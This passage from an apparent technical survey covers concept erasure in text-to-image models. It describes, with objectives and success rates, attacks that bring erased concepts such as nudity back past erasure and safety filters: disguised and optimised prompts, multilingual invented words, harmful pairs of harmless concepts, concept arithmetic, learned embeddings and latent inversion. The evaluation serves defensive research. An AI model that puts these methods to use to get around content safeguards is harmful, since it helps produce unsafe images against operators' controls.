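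EraseAnything, by Gao and colleagues (2025), is a training method built for FLUX. Lee and colleagues compared it with older methods on FLUX.1-dev, and trained ESD and Concept Ablation on the layers that EraseAnything specifies. For HiRM, they just replaced FLUX's CLIP encoder with the one they had already edited for Stable Diffusion. The middle columns show how often the prompts led to nudity.

| Defence on FLUX.1-dev | Ring-A-Bell attack prompts | I2P prompts | CLIP score |
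|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4.5% | 0.308 |
| UCE | 65% | 3.3% | 0.309 |
| ESD | 41% | 2.9% | 0.307 |
| HiRM | 38% | 3.2% | 0.308 |
| EraseAnything | 29% | 2.6% | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation | 12% | 1.8% | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM | 3% | 1.6% | 0.305 |

The I2P prompts rarely produce nudity on FLUX even without a defence, so the attack prompts are a more informative test. EraseAnything beats most of the older methods, but Concept Ablation does better in this test, though with a slightly lower CLIP score. HiRM's edited encoder prevents more than half of the successful attacks without any training on FLUX, while T5 still processes the original prompt. The combination in the last row performs best on both sets of prompts, presumably because each edit blocks a route that the other leaves open.

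Gong and colleagues tested several erasure methods on successively newer models, training each method separately on each model. MACE cut the rate of unsafe images by 70% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 63% on SDXL and 48% on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. ESD cut it by 45%, 37% and 24%, and SPM and GRACE were also less effective on newer models. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) drops the older objectives and instead erases concepts from flow-matching models by optimising a reward.

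Zhang and colleagues worked around FLUX's lack of cross-attention by applying their double projection to its embedding layers, which come before any mixing with the image. The input for each concept is fixed there, so the formula applies again and word position no longer interferes. On average, recognition of the erased object fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, and recognition of other objects fell by 0.6 points. UCE, applied to the same layers, left recognition of the erased object at 23.9% and lowered recognition of other objects by 2.2 points. The double projection's results are the best for object erasure on FLUX among the studies described here. However, the edit acts on individual words before the encoder combines them, so a description that avoids the erased name would probably still produce the object. The main comparison doesn't test such descriptions.

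Many video generators share FLUX's basic design and therefore its obstacles to erasure, which must also remove the concept from every frame. T2VUnlearning (2025) adapts ESD's negated target to video generators by training on velocities. There is still much less evidence on how well edited weights suppress a concept in video than in still images.

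## Harmful prompts disguised to pass as harmless

Every defence described so far relies on a limited set of examples, such as the keywords behind a projection or the prompts used in training. Far more texts than these can lead to the unwanted picture. CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts. The text encoder gives similar embeddings to many different texts, and the denoiser produces much the same picture from many different embeddings. Disguised prompts produce the unwanted picture through texts or embeddings that the defender's examples didn't cover.

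A disguised prompt can be easy to find. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from models edited with UCE and with Receler, a 2024 method that adds small erasing modules to the cross-attention layers. Both models suppressed nudity when a prompt described it, but often produced it when the prompt was lightly paraphrased. When paraphrasing by hand fails, attackers search automatically. Their methods differ in what the search optimises and how much of the model the attacker can see.

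### Matching a target embedding

One approach, used by the 2024 attack MMA-Diffusion, is to compute the embedding of a harmful prompt and then search for other words that produce nearly the same embedding. Unrelated words can do this in combination. Suppose that the embedding of "zebra" is $(1,0)$ and that the embeddings of words add up. Two unrelated words with the embeddings $(0.4,0.9)$ and $(0.5,-0.8)$ have cosin​e similarities with "zebra" of only 0.41 and 0.53, but their sum, $(0.9,0.1)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.99. A real encoder combines words in a more complicated way, but the search exploits the same effect.

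This search needs a text encoder but no denoiser. *MPDA* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMA-Diffusion also makes small changes to an input image to get it past image filters, and that this mainly works on models whose internals the attacker can access. That may be why *MacPrompt* classifies MMA-Diffusion as white-box, while Komaei Koma and colleagues classify it as black-box.

A prompt that exactly reproduced all of a harmful prompt's embeddings would get past a word list, but it would gain nothing against an erased denoiser, which would treat the two prompts alike. Ring-A-Bell, from 2023, aims at a different target. It takes the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$, adds a multiple $\eta$ of the averaged difference vector $\hat c$ described earlier, and looks for a token sequence $\hat P$ that comes close to the result:

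$$\min_{\hat P}\ \big\|f(\hat P)-\big(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Tokens are discrete, so Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the token sequences in a population that are closest to the target. They argue that defences mostly filter out or dissociate words directly related to a concept, leaving other associations between text and image intact. The table shows how often their 95 nudity prompts produced nudity. The last column counts a prompt as a success if any of three versions of the attack worked.

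| Model | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Stable Diffusion | 53% | 94% | 98% |
| ESD | 13% | 36% | 56% |
| Negative prompt | 4% | 35% | 49% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 2% | 42% | 58% |

Part of the increase comes from the attack adding more of the concept than the original prompt contained, rather than from evading a defence. This is why the undefended model's rate also rises, from 53% to 94%. Even so, all three defences let through many more images than the original prompts would suggest.

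Adding Stable Diffusion's safety checker to the ESD model reduced the rate for any of the three versions from 56% to 22%. For violence, it only lowered the rate from 86% to 84%, as expected, because the checker's list covers only sexual content.

Ring-A-Bell's objective doesn't exclude explicit words, and its prompts often contain them. In 2023 tests of hosted services, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and the image generator Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the nudity prompts until Hsu and colleagues altered the sensitive words. Each prompt needed an average of 34 to 45 token changes, depending on the service. SafeGuider detected almost all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, probably because the search is designed to put the concept into the prompt's embedding.

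### Searching with the erased model itself

An attacker who has the weights can ask the erased model directly which prompts bring the concept back. The attack in *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) uses the undefended model as a guide. In the notation used for ESD, with the original weights $\theta^*$, the edited weights $\theta$ and a harmful prompt $c$, it minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\hat P)\big\|^2 .$$

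If the edited model predicts the same noise for $\hat P$ as the original did for $c$, it will generate nearly the same image. The search uses gradients through the edited denoiser to adjust $\hat P$. On I2P, it converted about half of the prompts that existing defences had handled into prompts that produced inappropriate images.

UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack from *To Generate or Not?* (2023), uses an image of the concept instead of the second model. It adds noise to the image and searches for the prompt that best helps the erased model predict that noise. The paper proposes it as a benchmark for comparing defences. The attack is slow, and *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) states that attacks of this type often need thousands of steps to find one prompt that works.

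Their own method, also called ReLAPSe, trains a language model to write the prompts. It scores a candidate by how much it improves the erased model's prediction compared with an empty prompt, averaged over several noise levels:

$$R(\hat P)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},\varnothing)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},\hat P)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Suppose the latent comes from a photograph of a zebra. If the average error is 0.30 with the empty prompt and 0.27 with a candidate prompt, the candidate scores 0.03, the reduction in error. The language model writes a group of candidates, and training makes it more likely to write ones that score above the group's average. It can train on one picture or many. Training on many should teach it ways of wording prompts that work on new pictures without a new search.

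Editing the response to one word is not enough to erase a concept. ESD changes the denoiser's prediction for "zebra", but its objective doesn't directly constrain predictions for other token sequences. If one of those sequences still helps the denoiser recover the zebra from a noisy image, the denoiser has kept something useful for drawing zebras. A positive score doesn't prove this, because a prompt that describes only the meadow behind the zebra would also reduce the error, so the attacker still has to generate images and check them for zebras.

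Kolton and colleagues list *Prompting4Debugging* among the attacks that get no feedback from the denoiser, but this doesn't match the objective described above. ReLAPSe avoids computing gradients through the denoiser, but it still needs the denoiser's noise predictions. Hosted services don't return these, so attacks of this kind mainly concern models with open weights. Attackers who can input embeddings directly don't need to find real words, as the next section explains.

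### Searching with queries alone

SneakyPrompt (2024) used reinforcement learning and repeated queries to replace the sensitive tokens in a prompt with harmless ones. It targeted an ordinary model behind a filter, and Peng and colleagues note that the resulting prompts are often ungrammatical.

*MacPrompt* replaces each sensitive word with an invented one made from fragments of that word's translations into several languages. It searches over where to cut the translations and how to order the pieces, guided by a detector's score for the resulting image. The attack works because a text encoder trained mainly on English splits foreign words into small tokens, some of which still evoke the original meaning.

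For sexual content, all the disguised prompts passed a word list, 82% passed Latent Guard and 70% passed a trained text classifier. The researchers then tried the prompts on nine concept-removal defences for Stable Diffusion 2.1. With one image per prompt, between 24% and 62% of prompts succeeded, depending on the defence. With five images per prompt, the basis for the paper's headline figures, between 34% and 96% succeeded at least once. For violence, the highest five-image rate was 90%, but that was against SafeGen, a defence designed for sexual content. The attack also succeeded in 65% of attempts against DALL-E 3 and 96% against ByteDance's Doubao.

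The same method brought back harmless objects that ESD had erased. With one image per prompt, it succeeded in 32% of cases for cats and 64% for dogs. The search ran only against Stable Diffusion with its safety filter, so an attacker can prepare such prompts on an ordinary model and reuse them on others.

### BEAP and natural-language search

Komaei Koma and colleagues developed BEAP, an attack whose prompts are ordinary sentences. The attacker knows which concept the developer erased and starts with a prompt that describes it. A separate copy of a text encoder supplies a difference vector like Ring-A-Bell's, and the attack picks the common English words whose embeddings are closest to that vector. A language model uses these words as hints to write a batch of paraphrases. The attacked model generates an image from each one, and three automatic scores measure whether the concept is present,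 whether the image matches the starting prompt and how good the image looks. The language model receives the scores and writes a new batch, until a prompt passes all three tests or the search has generated 100 images.

The experiment used the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity rates to attack five erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with all filters switched off. NudeNet guided the search, and a different detector, OpenNSFW2, classified the results. The last column shows results under a stricter test that also requires the image to match the starting prompt and look good.

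| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) | BEAP | BEAP, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 99% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 95% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 97% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 99% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 99% | 55% |
| Average | 27% | 42% | 56.2% | 97.8% | 53% |

BEAP needed an average of 32 images per starting prompt, including the failed searches. Its average success rate was still about 95% without the hint words, so its success comes mostly from the language model's paraphrases and the feedback. The low strict score for UCE mainly reflects the poor quality of that model's images. Even the undefended model passed the strict test for only 17% of the original prompts.

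BEAP has a much higher success rate than UnlearnDiffAtk despite having less access, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to a better search. BEAP can try up to 100 images, while the no-attack column appears to use one image per prompt. If each image had an independent 6% chance of showing nudity, as the UCE figure suggests, 32 images would include at least one success 86% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the chance varies between prompts. A fair control would give simple paraphrases the same number of tries as BEAP.

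The many tries also create more chances for the detector to make a mistake. The paper reports fewer rounds of search under the looser test than under the strict one, which suggests that a search counted as successful once any of its images met the test. In that case, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless images would flag at least one of 32 about half the time. The strict results and the test on a harmless object, golf balls, are therefore useful. Receler had removed golf balls completely for the 50 original prompts, and BEAP brought them back for 92%. UCE had failed to erase them, since they appeared for 88% of the prompts without any attack.

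The experiments did not include RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO or AEGIS, which are designed to withstand attacks, so the 97.8% figure may not apply to them.

A service can also limit the number of queries. BEAP assumes that it can make all its queries and that each returns an image. Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, point out that operators can easily detect long series of queries. They train their attack on other models first, so that it needs only a few queries to the real target. The attack can be improved even when the service withholds some images. It tries small random changes to the weights of the language model that writes the prompts, then adjusts the weights in the direction of the changes that produced an image. Limiting queries and withholding images therefore make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

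### Readable prompts and perplexity checks

Optimised token strings have an obvious weakness, which is that they look like nonsense. A language model can measure this as perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the language model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Less predictable text scores higher. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts, 569 for BEAP's and 505 for the original I2P prompts. A filter with a threshold of, say, 2,000 would take little compute and would probably stop most of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, but BEAP's are too similar to the ones people write for it to catch.

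A separate gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 26% of BEAP's, but it also flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, presumably because people often write prompts as strings of keywords and artists' names. A service that used it as a filter could annoy many ordinary users while letting most of BEAP's prompts through. MacPrompt's prompts are only partly gibberish, since they put invented words in otherwise normal sentences. A strict spelling check might catch those words, but it would also flag many names and foreign words.

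The abstract of the BEAP paper claims that its prompts are undetectable to safety filters, but the experiments tested only perplexity and gibberish, neither of which measures what a prompt means. Latent Guard or SafeGuider might well recognise a fluent description of a naked person. The SafeGuider paper argues that a prompt can't lose its harmful meaning without weakening the image, which suggests that such a filter would catch BEAP's prompts. Testing this would require running BEAP with the filter in place.

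### Harmful combinations of harmless concepts

A prompt can produce a harmful image without containing a harmful word. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where each concept $v_i$ is safe in isolation but the image generated from all of them together is unsafe. For example, a syringe and white powder are each harmless, but a picture of both can depict drug use.

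In the earlier striped pony example, a defender can compute an embedding for a zebra, the concept to suppress. In the combined images, however, the harm lies in how people interpret the scene. The researchers found that CLIP's embeddings of these images lie near or between those of the harmless parts, and are not necessarily close to texts that name the harm. A similarity filter with a threshold low enough to catch these images would presumably also block many pictures of syringes in hospitals.

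The team collected 51 such pairs, in categories ranging from hate speech to restricted goods, and wrote 5,851 prompts that combine them. They trained their own classifier to decide whether an image contains both concepts and whether it is harmful. The table gives results for five of the 13 models. The team tested GPT-image-2, OpenAI's hosted model, on only 510 prompts.

| Model | Both concepts appear | No harmful combination, all prompts | No harmful combination when both concepts appear |
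|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 59% | 15% |
| SDXL | 77% | 28% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 9% | 3% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-image-2 | 88% | 16% | 4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest in the middle column mainly because it often fails to draw both concepts. When it does draw them, the result is nearly always harmful, so models that follow prompts more closely produce more harmful images. The figure for FLUX.1 is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts for which it had drawn the right concepts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows almost the same pattern, although its images weren't used to select the prompts. The prompts described a harmful scene, so these rates don't show how often users would get one by accident.

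Existing filters handled this content poorly. Stable Diffusion's safety checker detected none of the harmful combinations, and Q16 detected 53%. A text classifier flagged 83% of the prompts, but its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the harmless cases. Training on examples raised one image classifier's detection rate from 21% to 91% when the test contained the same pairs as the training data, but the rate reached only 68% for new pairs. Defenders also can't list every harmful pair in advance, because a thousand everyday concepts form 499,500 pairs and a new meme can make a previously innocent pair offensive.

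A prompt filter can also miss a harmful request if it checks each part separately. *MPDA* describes an attack that splits a harmful request into parts, many of which pass a filter individually. The attack generates a picture from the harmless parts, then rewords the rest and adds them by editing the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder version, giving GPT-image-2 a harmless picture of one concept from a pair and asking it to add the other. The model combined the two in 41% of cases, less often than when it worked from text alone. Of the combined pictures, 73% were harmful. To catch these requests, a service would have to check the finished image, or check the original picture and the requested edit together.

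Erasure has a different problem with harmful pairs, because users may legitimately want each concept on its own. The researchers applied several erasure methods to SDXL for ten of the pairs. The best result raised the share of prompts without a harmful combination from 23% to 45%. Much of that gain came from the model failing to draw the requested pair, which appeared in 61% of images, down from 81%. The edited model also drew unrelated pairs correctly 71% of the time, down from 89%.

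## Recovering an erased concept without its prompt

Some attackers can do more than disguise a single text prompt. They can combine several prompts in one generation, give the model a vector in place of a word, or choose the noise from which the image starts. These attacks need more access than typed prompts do, but they also help test whether an edit removed a concept from the denoiser or only disconnected it from certain words.

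### Concept arithmetic

When a generator accepts several weighted prompts, the denoiser makes one prediction per prompt, and the software adds or subtracts each prompt's effect. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, used this to rebuild an erased concept from prompts that the erasure had barely affected. Their attack requires only an interface for weighted prompts, with no optimisation or access to the model's weights. They cite Midjourney and Stability AI as companies that offer such an interface.

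Let $g(c)$ be the guidance for a concept $c$, meaning the difference that its prompt makes to the noise prediction, multiplied by the guidance scale. Let $g^*(c)$ be the same quantity in the original model. The attack relies on two assumptions. One is that guidance is roughly additive:

$$g^*(c_1+c_2)=g^*(c_1)+g^*(c_2).$$

The plus sign on the left combines meanings, so that "car" and "fast" make "sports car". The other assumption is that erasure fades with distance from the erased concept $c_t$. Petsiuk and Saenko write the erased model's guidance as a mixture,

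$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+\big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c),\qquad \lambda(c)=\exp\!\big(-|c-c_t|/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $y_0$ is the guidance that the erasure puts in place of the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the effect fades. The suppression $\lambda$ is 1 at $c_t$ itself and approaches 0 for unrelated concepts. This is plausible for methods such as ESD and UCE, which specify new outputs only for the erased concept and perhaps a few neighbours.

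The main proposition concerns a third concept $c_d$, which the paper calls a detour. If the detour is far enough from $c_t$, then

$$g(c_t+c_d)-g(c_d)\;\to\;g^*(c_t).$$

The detour and the combination are both far from $c_t$, where suppression is close to zero, so the erased model gives nearly the original guidance for each. By additivity, the difference between these two guidance terms is approximately the original guidance for $c_t$.

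In the paper's example, the erased concept is a zebra, and the attacker recovers it with the help of two prompts about cake. Suppose guidance has only two coordinates, with $(1,0)$ for "zebra" and $(0,1)$ for "cake", and the erasure replaces the zebra guidance with zero. The original model would give $(1,1)$ for "a cake in the shape of a zebra". If the erasure weakens the guidance for that prompt by 20%, the erased model gives $(0.8,0.8)$. It still gives $(0,1)$ for "a cake". Subtracting the second from the first leaves $(0.8,-0.2)$, or 0.8 of the zebra guidance minus 0.2 of the cake guidance. The attacker adds this to the guidance for an ordinary prompt such as "a zebra standing in a field", which no longer produces a zebra by itself.

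This works less well the more the erasure suppresses the combined prompt. At 60% suppression, the subtraction would leave $(0.4,-0.6)$, which pushes the image away from cakes more strongly than towards zebras. Petsiuk and Saenko therefore chose "in the shape of" over "a cake and a zebra" to keep the combined prompt close to "cake", where they expect less suppression. An attacker can also use several detours together. With three that each behave like the cake, the zebra components add up to 2.4, while the three unwanted components of −0.2 point in different directions.

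Another version of the attack uses the anchor instead of a detour. If the erasure redirected "zebra" to "horse" and left "horse" alone, then

$$g(\text{zebra})-g(\text{horse})=(1-\lambda)\,\big[g^*(\text{zebra})-g^*(\text{horse})\big].$$

Unless the erasure is perfect, the direction from horse to zebra remains, and a larger weight can make up for its reduced length. Petsiuk and Saenko recommend using a broader category as the anchor to resist this attack. If "robot" is the anchor for R2-D2, subtracting "robot" also pushes the image away from R2-D2. This advice conflicts with Bui and colleagues' finding that close neighbours make the least damaging anchors, so a defender may have to accept some collateral damage to resist the attack.

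Petsiuk and Saenko tested the attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which Concept Ablation, ESD or UCE had erased an object or character, such as a zebra, a golf ball or Snoopy. They measured recovery as the share of images whose CLIP score with the concept's name exceeded a chosen percentile of the original model's scores, so the original model's rate at the 90th percentile is 10%. At every percentile, the attacks gave a higher rate than ordinary prompts on the same erased models. Against ESD and UCE, they raised the rate manyfold, in some cases from zero. They also worked against Concept Ablation with its default 100 training steps, but less well after 200.

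ESD and UCE suppressed the concepts more strongly, but they also changed other images more. After ESD erased R2-D2, the model often also failed to draw C-3PO. When Petsiuk and Saenko attacked models that had nudity erased, some produced more nudity than the original model. As with Ring-A-Bell, this comparison favours the attack, because the original model received ordinary prompts without the added guidance.

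Additivity fails when a combination means something other than the sum of its parts. For example, adding the guidance for "hot" to the guidance for "dog" will not give a hot dog. The paper claims additivity only for some concepts, and its two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The detour has to be distant enough to escape the erasure, but the combined prompt must still contain an ordinary zebra, and a zebra made of icing may not qualify. The mixture formula is also a simplification, since real edits need not move the guidance along a straight line between the original and $y_0$. The proposition is therefore more useful for explaining why such attacks can work than for predicting how well they will work.

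Petsiuk and Saenko argue that blocking the attack in the weights would require changing the model's response to all concepts, not just those near the erased one. A hosted service could more easily filter each weighted prompt separately. This could catch "A cake in the shape of a zebra", which still names the zebra, but an attacker might avoid the name. Petsiuk and Saenko suggest subtracting "Pokémon" from "Zebstrika", the name of a zebra-like Pokémon, but don't report a test of this.

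### Learned embeddings

An attacker who has the erased model's weights can search for a vector instead of words. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted textual inversion, a technique that people normally use to teach an image generator a new object from a few photographs. The technique adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and looks for the embedding $v$ that best helps the denoiser remove noise from the example pictures:

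$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,c(v)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $c(v)$ is a prompt containing the made-up word. This is the denoiser's ordinary training loss, except that the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only $v$ changes. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for real tokens with much the same objective. Given photographs of zebras, textual inversion instead finds a vector that can bring zebras back in new prompts and with any starting noise.

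The attack needs the erased model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, some example pictures from an image search and a moderate amount of computing power. Pham and colleagues did not let the attacker change the weights, because further training on examples would be a trivial way to bring the concept back. (*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning does restore concepts erased by ESD and UCE.)

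They tested each of seven defences on the ten objects from the ESD paper. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over the ten. Forget-Me-Not weakens cross-attention to the concept's name, and Selective Amnesia retrains the model to draw substitute pictures.

| Defence | Prompt names the object | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | not tested |
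| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The averages hide large differences between objects. With ESD, the attack recovered parachutes in 94% of images but golf balls in only 29%. With Forget-Me-Not, it recovered parachutes in 93% and churches in none. Pham and colleagues note that models on which the attack failed could also produce poor images from unrelated prompts, so some of the resistance may come from general damage to the model.

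The attack also worked on faces and styles. For two film stars, average recognition rose from 8% to 67%. For artists' styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that an image matched the artist's own work. The average rating rose from 1.3 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned embedding.

The last two rows of the table cover negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Plain textual inversion failed against both, so Pham and colleagues included the defence in the attack's objective and searched for a vector that cancels the subtraction. Their attack overcame these defences, but it is not evidence about erasure because neither method changes the model's weights.

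For the other five methods, success is evidence that the denoiser still holds the concept, because the attack doesn't change the denoiser. The vector contains very little information about what a zebra looks like. It has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the denoiser has to produce stripes, legs and a mane in a new pose for every starting noise. Pham and colleagues also placed the recovered concepts in new scenes, and the erased models did this about as well as the original. Embeddings learned on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased also produced that style in the original Stable Diffusion. Pham and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly filter the input, and that the concept remains in the model under a different embedding.

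### Running the denoiser backwards

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which adds no randomness between steps, the prompt and the starting noise (the initial latent) fully determine the image. Inversion runs the steps in reverse to estimate the starting latent from which the model would generate a given image, such as a photograph of a zebra.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used inversion to examine nine erasure methods. They reasoned that if a model has forgotten churches, no likely starting latent should lead to a good picture of one. They inverted captioned pictures of erased concepts and regenerated them, then measured how closely each result matched the original picture. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, for which higher is better. They also measured how ordinary the starting latents were:

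$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(L_E,L_N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(L_R,L_N)}.$$

Here $L_E$, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are the log-likelihood distributions of latents from pictures of the erased concept, latents from unrelated COCO photographs, and real random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. A ratio near 1 means that the erased concept's latents are about as likely as those of other pictures. A large ratio would suggest that the erasure had pushed the concept into an unlikely region.

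Erasure barely changed either measure. For churches, the PSNR was between 28.71 and 28.76 in the seven edited models and 28.71 in the unedited one, while the ratio was between 1.78 and 2.17 in the edited models and 2.06 in the unedited one. For each picture they tried, Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten well-separated latents that all produced roughly the same image, so blocking individual latents would not be a practical defence.

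Those inversions used captions, which an erased model may work against. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, use an empty prompt instead. The difficulty is that each reverse step depends on its own result:

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. Standard inversion avoids this by giving the denoiser the previous latent $z_{t-1}$, and the small errors accumulate over the steps. TINA instead searches at each step for a $z_t$ that makes the two sides equal. The erased model then generates a picture from the final latent, again with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks whether the concept is back.

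Xiang and colleagues tested this on models that no longer drew the tench, a fish and one of the ten standard objects. Against the attack-resistant method STEREO, two white-box prompt attacks succeeded in 0% and 2% of cases, learned embeddings in 2%, and TINA in 72%. Against the other four methods, TINA succeeded in 68% to 78% of cases.

This success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the attack succeeds on the unedited model. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that baseline for Van Gogh's style, using an improved version of the inversion attack. The table gives the share of images that a classifier attributed to Van Gogh.

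| Model | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Text-free inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Concept Ablation | 12% | 77% | 14% | 72% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inversion reaches only 76% on the unedited model, so rates of 68% to 72% after erasure mean the erasure barely weakened this attack. STEREO reduced the rate noticeably, and VisualErase reduced it to zero.

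This is probably because most erasure objectives don't require the model to respond differently when the prompt is empty and the noisy latent already looks a little like a Van Gogh. AdvUnlearn is the clearest case because it modifies the text encoder, so text-free inversion works on essentially the original denoiser.

Inversion is a limited practical threat because the attacker needs the model's weights and must already have a picture of the concept, and mostly gets that same picture back. Its main use is to test what the model can still generate, but the validity of that test depends on how much information about the concept the attacker supplied.

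### Whether the attacker supplied the knowledge

A successful attack would reveal nothing about what a model has stored if the input were strong enough to make any model draw anything. This is a serious objection for inversion, because a starting latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, the same number as the compressed picture, and so could in principle encode the whole picture.

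Inversion can recover a picture even from a denoiser that has learned nothing about the concept it shows. Suppose a denoiser always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then multiplies the latent by a constant below 1, and each generation step divides it by the same constant. An attacker who inverts a photograph of a zebra in this model and then generates from the result gets the photograph back exactly. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice. They inverted target pictures in a denoiser with random weights, which had learned nothing about any concept, and it still produced recognisable versions of them.

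The imaginary denoiser does leave a clue. Real starting noise has a squared length of about 16,384, one for each entry, while the zebra's latent shrinks almost to zero. TINA+, the version of the attack in the table's last column, checks for this. If $z_0$ is the latent of the target picture and $D$ is the number of entries, adding real noise up to step $t$ gives an expected squared length of

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D,$$

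where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. TINA+ penalises any latent whose squared length lies far below this value. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the inverted latents followed the expected curve reasonably well, while in the random denoiser the squared length moved in the opposite direction. But the check looks at only one number per step. A latent could have the right length and still carry the zebra in its details, so passing the check rules out one kind of false positive and not all of them.

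The ratio in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* would not detect the imaginary denoiser. The latents of church pictures and of unrelated photographs would both shrink almost to zero, giving a ratio near 1, as in a model with nothing erased. The PSNR figures raise a similar doubt, because the value for the tench was 31.41 in all seven edited models and in the unedited one. This suggests that the autoencoder and the inversion procedure determine the score, regardless of what the denoiser retains about the tench.

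Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The regenerated picture had a PSNR of only 15, compared with about 26 for the intact church, so its average squared error was more than ten times as large. The latent's log-likelihood was also further from that of typical noise, at about seven standard deviations compared with about two for the intact church. Inversion in a trained model therefore depends on something the model has learned. However, the test used a single picture, and it doesn't show that the model has learned what churches look like, because the same result could arise if the model had learned only that edges in photographs usually continue from one patch to the next.

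Rusanovsky and colleagues also use "memory" broadly. They count a model as remembering a picture if it can generate it, whether the ability comes from the training data or from generalisation. That definition weakens both the objection and the conclusion, because a model can then "remember" a picture it has never seen.

The controls for learned embeddings address the objection more directly. Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zero. Textual inversion recovered the zero much less well from the model trained without it. They also tried four film characters on the ordinary Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the image collection they searched as a guide to its training data, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appear rarely or not at all. The technique worked much better for the two common characters.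 These comparisons are small and are presented as example images without success rates, but they support the view that a learned embedding mostly retrieves what the model has already learned.

The objection is weakest against concept arithmetic. The attacker supplies only words and weights, so any stripes in the picture must come from the model.

VisualErase trains the denoiser, both with the original prompt and with an empty one, to turn noisy Van Gogh pictures into realistic versions of the same scenes. TINA+ then recovered the style in none of the images. The model still worked on ordinary captions, with an FID of 14.7 compared with the original model's 14.0, so TINA+ can't extract Van Gogh's style from every working model. The result is weaker evidence that VisualErase removed the knowledge, because its training changes the behaviour that the inversion measures.

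A stronger control for inversion would follow Pham and colleagues' missing-digit experiment. A researcher would train a full image generator on data without zebras, invert photographs of zebras in it, and compare the recovery rate with that of a model with zebras erased. If the two rates were the same, inversion would provide no evidence that the erased model had kept anything specific to zebras. Probes that give a model part of a picture to complete need the same comparison, because the visible part also supplies information.

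## Erased concepts that return through backdoors or further training

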